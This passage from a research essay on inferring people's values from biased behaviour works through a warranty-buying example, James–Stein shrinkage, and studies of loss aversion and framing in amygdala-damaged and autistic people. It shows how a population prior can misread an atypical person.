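These results are compatible because they concern different cases. Theorem 2 concerns an adversarially chosen person and data that this person would almost never produce. Skalse and Abate's negative results cover representative, unlimited data and quite ordinary planners, but an adversary chooses the person's values. They call a planner unsafe if there is even one bad pair of reward functions. Theorem 3 describes the average result with data from a given person, so it comes closest to a typical case if its assumptions hold.

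The studies also differ in how much the observer knows beforehand. In Hong and colleagues' grids, only the value of the goal was unknown, so the observer couldn't explain behaviour by moving large rewards from one step to another. Skalse and Abate mostly allow every possible reward function, but they recognise that restricting the possibilities can help. For example, if the person values only one particular step, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. The inference will also very probably be safe if the observer considers only a set of reward functions on which the planner is safe, and the true reward function very probably belongs to that set.

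Improving a prior over planners is therefore worthwhile, but works best alongside evidence about what people value. Researchers don't need to measure β precisely if they only want to know which policy is best for someone. They have more reason to study how people discount the future and what they believe about the world, and to find tasks in which some rewards are known. Even then, they are unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people vary widely.

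Under Theorem 3, a model that fits people better on average can still give some of them a weaker guarantee. The theorem averages over one person's data, so each person's bound depends on how well the model describes that person. Suppose D is 0.01 for 99 people and 1 for the hundredth, and a new prior lowers it to 0.005 for the 99 but raises it to 1.2 for the hundredth. Average D falls from 0.020 to 0.017, and the bound on the average error falls with it, but the guarantee for the hundredth person gets weaker.

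## People whose errors the prior does not cover

The hundredth person's behaviour may look perfectly ordinary. Suppose that an assistant shops for people, and that a store offers each of them a $100 warranty on a washing machine. Let v be what the warranty is really worth to a person, in dollars above or below its price. Most people overestimate the chance of a breakdown, which adds a bias, b, to the amount they would pay. The assistant observes only the sum:

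y = v + b

Someone with y = 30 would pay up to $130. Across the population, v is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The bias is also normally distributed, with mean 20 and standard deviation 5, and does not depend on v. The assistant knows these numbers exactly.

To estimate v, the assistant starts by subtracting the average bias:

y − 20 = v + (b − 20)

The right-hand side is v plus an error that averages zero. The variance of v is 10² = 100 and the variance of the error is 5² = 25, so differences in value account for 100/125, or 80 per cent, of the variation in what people would pay. Bayes' rule keeps that share of the remainder:

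estimate of v = 0.8(y − 20)

The variance that remains is 0.8 × 25 = 20, which is a standard deviation of about 4.5.

Dan is a typical customer, with v = 10 and b = 20. He would pay $130, so the assistant estimates his v at 8 and buys him the warranty. Carol also has v = 10, but she judges the chance of a breakdown accurately, so her b is 0. She would pay $110, so the assistant estimates her v at −8 and turns down a warranty worth $10 more to her than it costs.

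| How the assistant estimates v | Dan (true value 10) | Carol (true value 10) | Typical error over everyone (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes behaviour at face value: y | 30 | 10 | 20.6 |
| Subtracts the average bias: y − 20 | 10 | −10 | 5.0 |
| Applies Bayes' rule: 0.8(y − 20) | 8 | −8 | 4.5 |

The assistant has no reason to suspect that Carol is unusual. Only about one person in 30,000 has a bias as low as hers, but the assistant never sees the bias on its own, and the amount she would pay for the warranty is not unusual, since 19 per cent of people would pay less. Watching her buy more warranties would not help, because it would only measure y more precisely, and the assistant already knows y.

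The assistant is also right about most people who behave as Carol does, since about 96 per cent of customers with y = 10 are better off without the warranty. Subtracting 20 is more accurate than taking behaviour at face value for the 98 per cent of the population whose bias is above 10.

### Shrinkage, and how statisticians limit it

When the assistant estimates Carol's v at −8, it implicitly estimates her bias at 18, close to the average of 20. Statisticians call this pull towards the average *shrinkage* and have long known that it can make estimates for unusual cases less accurate.

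In 1955 Charles Stein shocked his colleagues by proving that anyone who estimates three or more quantities at once can do better than to estimate each from its own data alone. Bradley Efron's chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* illustrates the method that Stein and Willard James published in 1961, using 18 baseball players. Each player had batted 45 times, and the task was to predict his average over the rest of the season. If x is a player's average so far and m is the mean for all the players, the prediction is

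m + c(x − m), where c = 1 − (N − 3)σ²/S

N is the number of players, σ² is the variance that luck alone would produce in one player's average, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the players' averages from the mean m. If the players differ little more than luck would explain, S is small and c is close to zero, so the formula moves each player's estimate most of the way to the mean. Here c was about 0.21, and the total squared error of the predictions was 28 per cent of what it would have been without shrinkage.

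Roberto Clemente had the best start, with 18 hits (.400). The formula predicted .294, and he went on to hit .346. Baseball fans knew he was an extraordinary hitter, but the formula treated most of his lead as luck. The pattern is clearer in a simulation from the same chapter, which had ten true values, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13, but for the outlying value it raised the error from 1.08 to 2.04.

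Efron and Morris pointed out in 1971 that an ordinary Bayes estimate has the same weakness when the true value is far from the prior mean. In 1972 they proposed a compromise, *limited translation*. The statistician shrinks every estimate as before, but never moves it more than a fixed distance from the individual's own data. With a limit of one standard error, which is .066 for the baseball players, Clemente's prediction rises to .334. In this example the limit protects people like Clemente and loses only about 10 per cent of the overall gain.

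The limit does not protect Carol. Clemente's .400 average is a noisy measure of his ability, but his average becomes more reliable with every game. After 400 turns at bat, the same formula would keep about 70 per cent of his distance from the mean. The assistant has no such measure of v. Suppose it uses y instead and never moves an estimate more than 5 away from y. Carol's estimate rises to 5, which has the right sign, but Dan's rises to 25, and most customers are like Dan. If the assistant uses y − 20, the direct estimate for Carol is −10, so the limit could only move her estimate from −8 towards −10, further from the truth.

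### Loss aversion after amygdala damage

Some people may lack a common bias for a medical reason. In *Amygdala damage eliminates monetary loss aversion* (2010), Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs tested two people with damage to both amygdalae, brain regions involved in fear. They report that both people responded normally to changes in a gamble's average payoff and risk, but were far less loss averse than matched controls. An assistant that assumed the usual loss aversion would misread them, as well as the many loss-tolerant people in the general population.

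Later research only partly supports this. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010) studied twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare congenital condition that had destroyed the amygdala in both. The researchers tested for the *framing effect*, in which people gamble more when the safe option is described as losing €40 of €50 than when it is described as keeping €10. The 20 controls gambled 23 percentage points more often in the loss version. The sisters gambled 15 and 18 points more often, well within the normal range. They also gambled more than an estimated nine in ten healthy people would, though with two patients this difference was not statistically significant.

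Framing and loss aversion are different biases, so the two lesion studies don't contradict each other. But *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* (Canessa and Motterlini, 2013) notes conflicting findings on the amygdala's role in loss aversion itself. A 2007 brain imaging study found no role for the amygdala, while a later one found that people who regulated their emotions reduced both their loss aversion and their amygdala's response to losses. *Deciding for Future Selves Reduces Loss Aversion* still described the question as open in 2017.

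Results from other tasks also conflict. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, two patients with amygdala damage collected tokens in a game while a predator might wake up and catch them. They spent less time in the safe area than controls and seemed to adjust less to the size of a possible loss, although the second result was borderline. But *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* concludes that damage to the neighbouring hippocampus, not the amygdala, changes how people respond to possible losses.

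An observer who knows which part of the brain produces a pattern still can't tell from that whether to count it in v or in b. If the original result is correct, loss aversion might be an emotional disturbance, and people without an amygdala might show what everyone's considered preferences would look like. Other effects of such damage make this less convincing. Rosenberger and colleagues found that five people with damage to part of the amygdala learned from good outcomes in a non-social task but not from bad ones, which looks like a handicap. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the generosity of five people with such damage fell more steeply than usual as the recipient became socially more distant from them. Few people would say that the damage had corrected a bias in favour of strangers.

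More common conditions also seem to raise or lower loss aversion. In *Reduced loss aversion in pathological gambling and alcohol dependence*, Genauck, Quester and colleagues (2017) found less loss aversion in 19 pathological gamblers and 15 people with alcohol dependence than in 17 healthy controls. *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* reports more loss aversion in people who had attempted suicide. An assistant that wrongly corrects for loss aversion accepts worse bets, which pathological gamblers can ill afford.

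### Framing effects in autism

Researchers have studied larger groups of autistic people, and their estimates have changed a great deal. In 2008 De Martino and colleagues compared 14 autistic people with 15 controls and found that the framing effect was 3.62 standard deviations smaller in the autistic group, an extremely large difference for psychology.

Shah, Catmur and Bird (2016) calculated in *Emotional decision-making in autism spectrum disorder* that four people per group would be enough to detect the difference if this figure were right. They tested 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults and found a difference of 0.80 standard deviations. Both groups showed a framing effect. In *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts* (Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues, 2024), the framing effect was 5 percentage points for 27 autistic adults and 24.7 points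 for 25 others. The difference was about 0.85 standard deviations, calculated from the published means and spreads.

So the finding has held up, but at about a quarter of its original size. A difference of 0.8 leaves a lot of overlap between the groups. If both have bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a randomly chosen autistic person has a smaller framing effect than a randomly chosen non-autistic person only about 71 per cent of the time.

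The gap is even smaller for another bias. Farmer, Baron-Cohen and Skylark (2017), in *People With Autism Spectrum Conditions Make More Consistent Decisions*, asked 90 autistic adults and 212 controls to choose between products, such as two USB drives, one with more capacity and one with a longer lifespan. Each choice also included a decoy that was slightly worse than one of the two products. People rarely choose the decoy, but it makes the product it resembles more popular. Changing the decoy reversed autistic participants' preferences less often than it reversed those of controls, by 0.26 standard deviations.

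Studies have found several biases to be weaker in autistic people, but this does not mean that autistic people are less biased in general. *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* lists some of them, including the conjunction fallacy from the Linda problem. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* (Hartman, Glassman and Hartman, 2025) adds the tendency of people who know little about something to overrate their performance at it. A popular explanation is that autistic people rely less on intuition and more on deliberation. *Thinking, fast and slow on the autism spectrum*, a study of 74 autistic and 132 other participants, supports this.

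But *Rethinking Fast and Slow Processing in Autism* (Taylor, Farmer and colleagues, 2022) reports four larger studies, one comparing 200 autistic adults with 200 others, that found no difference on tests of intuition and deliberation after accounting for general cognitive ability. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* (Bastan, Beck and Surtees, 2024) found no difference either, in two matched groups of 24. It also describes two studies of a task in which people draw beads until they can say which of two jars the beads come from. Autistic adolescents asked for more beads than the comparison group in one study, while autistic adults asked for fewer in the other and decided after a single bead half the time.

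Molins and colleagues' averages show how an assistant would misjudge autistic people's attitude to risk. Non-autistic participants gambled on 53 per cent of trials in the loss version and 29 per cent in the gain version, so an assistant might take the midpoint, 41 per cent, as their real attitude. If it then saw people only in the loss version, it would subtract 12 points from everyone's figure. Autistic participants gambled on 35.5 per cent of trials in that version, so the assistant would put their real attitude at 23.5 per cent. The midpoint of their own two figures is 33 per cent, so the correction would make them look much more cautious than they are.

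Molins and colleagues also had participants play the ultimatum game, in which someone offers a share of €20 and the participant can accept it or refuse and leave both players with nothing. Autistic participants accepted 21 of 45 offers on average, and the others accepted 14. Economists have traditionally called it irrational to refuse money, but a person who turns down €3 out of €20 may care more about fairness than about €3. On that view, the autistic participants accepted more offers because they had different values, or placed less weight on fairness, and not because they made fewer errors. An assistant that used them as a model of unbiased choice would then discard other people's concern for fairness as an error.

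### Whose error should count?

Christiano judges his research ideas by something like the worst-case standard. He proposes a way of training an AI system, looks for a plausible story in which the system goes badly wrong, and changes the proposal if he finds one, even if the story is not especially likely. He is concerned with catastrophic failures, and a declined warranty is not one. Still, his approach suits situations where the frequency of failure is unknown, as it is here, because nobody knows how many people make errors that psychologists have never measured.

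A different argument concerns fairness. Errors that come from the prior don't even out over a person's life, as random errors tend to. If Carol judges all risks accurately, the assistant will also misread her about phone and travel insurance, always in the same direction. Switching to another assistant won't help if its developers used the same psychology. The correction that harms her is also what makes the assistant useful to other people, such as Dan. The chapter on James–Stein estimation describes statisticians as protecting individuals from the "tyranny of the majority", which is partly why many still prefer to estimate each case from its own data.

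Defenders of the average-case standard can reply that every inference about a person relies on a prior. Taking Carol at face value assumes that her bias is zero. That is true of her, but taking everyone at face value would mean selling warranties to many people who would be better off without them.

The worst-case standard also needs assumptions. If a bias can be any size, every estimate of v can be wrong by any amount, so the standard gives no basis for choosing between them. If the assistant assumes that b lies between 0 and 40, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is y minus the midpoint of that range, or y − 20. This puts Carol at −10, which is no better than the average-case estimate. If the assistant assumes a range of 0 to 25, it subtracts 12.5 and puts her at −2.5. Someone still has to choose the range, and the result depends on that choice just as the average-case estimate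 depends on the prior.

The standard is more useful for deciding when the assistant should act without asking. With b between 0 and 40, Carol's v could be anything from −30 to 10, so the assistant can't tell whether she should buy and would have to ask her. But it would have to ask 93 per cent of all customers, because the sign of v is certain only for those with y below 0 or above 40. A less demanding rule would be to ask whenever the 95 per cent interval around the Bayesian estimate includes zero. The assistant would then ask 67 per cent of customers. Carol is only just included, because if the warranty were worth $8 more to her than its price, instead of $10, the assistant would decline it without asking.

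The better standard therefore seems to depend on how the inconvenience of a question compares with the harm a mistake could do. An assistant that asked about every warranty would be pointless. Before it sells someone's house, a question is a minor inconvenience by comparison, and the argument for protecting Carol is much stronger.

### Widening the prior

The assistant could assume that unusual biases are more common than a normal distribution implies, but this would do little to correct its estimate for Carol. Suppose it assumes that 5 per cent of people have a bias with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 5, around the same mean. A bias of zero becomes far more probable, but the estimate for Carol moves only from −8 to −7.8. Her y of 10 is typical of the other 95 per cent, so it lowers the probability that she belongs to the more variable group from 5 to 3.4 per cent.

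Heavier tails make a large difference only when the behaviour is extreme. For someone with y = 70, the original prior gives an estimate of 40 for v, and the new one gives about 11. The new estimate is much better if the person has v = 10 and b = 60, but much worse if they have v = 50 and b = 20. The assistant now attributes most of y to bias because it gave the heavier tails to b. If it had given them to v, it would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour.

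The prior could also include several types of people, as Bruhin and colleagues did for gambles. Suppose the bias averages 20 among 90 per cent of customers and 0 among the other 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 in both types. Carol's behaviour is equally probable under either type, because her y of 10 is halfway between the two averages. The odds that she belongs to the first type therefore stay at 9 to 1, and the assistant's estimate of her v rises only to −6.4. Unlike Bruhin and colleagues, the assistant can't tell from behaviour which type Carol belongs to. If other evidence showed that she belongs to the second, the assistant would estimate her v at 8.

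It might use a diagnosis for this. Carol might belong to a group whose average bias is lower by 0.8 standard deviations, the difference that Shah, Catmur and Bird found for framing. The group's average bias would then be 16, and Carol's estimate would be 0.8(10 − 16) = −4.8, which still has the wrong sign. If the difference were 3.62 standard deviations, as in the 2008 study, the group's average would be about 2 and her estimate 6.5. A designer who had trusted that study would have thought the diagnosis nearly solved the problem. Such a system would also misread the fairly large number of group members who have the usual bias.

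Efron raises the general problem of which other people an individual should learn from. Carol could be grouped by age, occupation, diagnosis or experience with washing machines, and each grouping would give a different average. For the rarest conditions there may be no usable average, since two patients provide very little evidence about how bias varies among people like them.

### Evidence from the person

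The assistant could instead look for evidence about Carol herself. Because it knows the sum of v and b, anything that reveals one also reveals the other. It could measure her bias by asking how many washing machines in a hundred she thinks break down, or measure the warranty's value to her by asking a year later whether she was glad to have it.

Suppose each answer indicates her true v of 10, give or take a standard error of 5. Bayes' rule weights each piece of evidence by the inverse of its variance, so after one answer the estimate is

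(−8/20 + 10/25) / (1/20 + 1/25) = 0

The estimate is about 3 after two such answers and 8 after ten. These answers also provide the direct estimate that limited translation needs. If the assistant's estimate always stays within 5 of what Carol has told it, the assistant can estimate her v at 5 after a single answer, without changing anything for Dan.

This method works only if the answers have no shared bias. If Carol's machine never breaks down, she may regret buying the warranty even though it was worth having. If that regret lowers all her answers by 15, they will average −5, and asking her more often will only make the assistant more confident of a wrong answer. Stated confidence had a similar flaw in Bernheim and colleagues' experiments.

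People may also be poor judges of how they think. In studies by Taylor and colleagues and by Bastan and colleagues, autistic participants rated their own thinking as less intuitive than other participants rated theirs, but performed no differently on the tests. An assistant that asked people how much they rely on intuition, and adjusted its prior to match, would have introduced a difference that did not appear in the test results.

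Response times are easier to collect, since the assistant can record them without asking anything. People tend to decide slowly when two options seem about equally good. But how good an option seems depends on v + b, so a slow decision about a $110 warranty mostly confirms that Carol's y is 10. Response times could separate v from b if we made another assumption about the planner, namely that the bias works differently from the value, for example by giving one option a head start that matters most in quick decisions.

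Evidence from unusual groups is not encouraging either. One twin in Talmi and colleagues' study decided faster than the controls and the other more slowly, yet the twins showed nearly the same framing effect. Farmer and colleagues found that autistic participants took longer to choose, but the extra time did not explain why their choices were more consistent.

Measuring a bias in one person by changing the conditions seems more promising. The assistant could describe the same warranty in two ways and see whether Carol's answer changes. This is how the framing experiments work, and it assumes only that wording should not affect what something is worth, which few people dispute. But it takes time. Molins and colleagues gave each person 16 choices in each version, which measures an individual's framing effect with a standard error of roughly 17 percentage points if the choices are independent.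 That is not much smaller than the average effect of 25 points. Shah, Catmur and Bird used 96 choices in each version, which reduces the standard error to about 7 points, but their procedure took an hour and measured only one bias.

Like a staged run of failures, such a test is practical only if the assistant has some idea whom to test and for what. Carol's behaviour looks normal, so the assistant can't use it to select her for testing. It could test people at random, or test everyone before high-stakes decisions. It could also let people ask for a test when they think it has misread them, although Carol would first have to find out that the assistant had turned down the warranty, and why.
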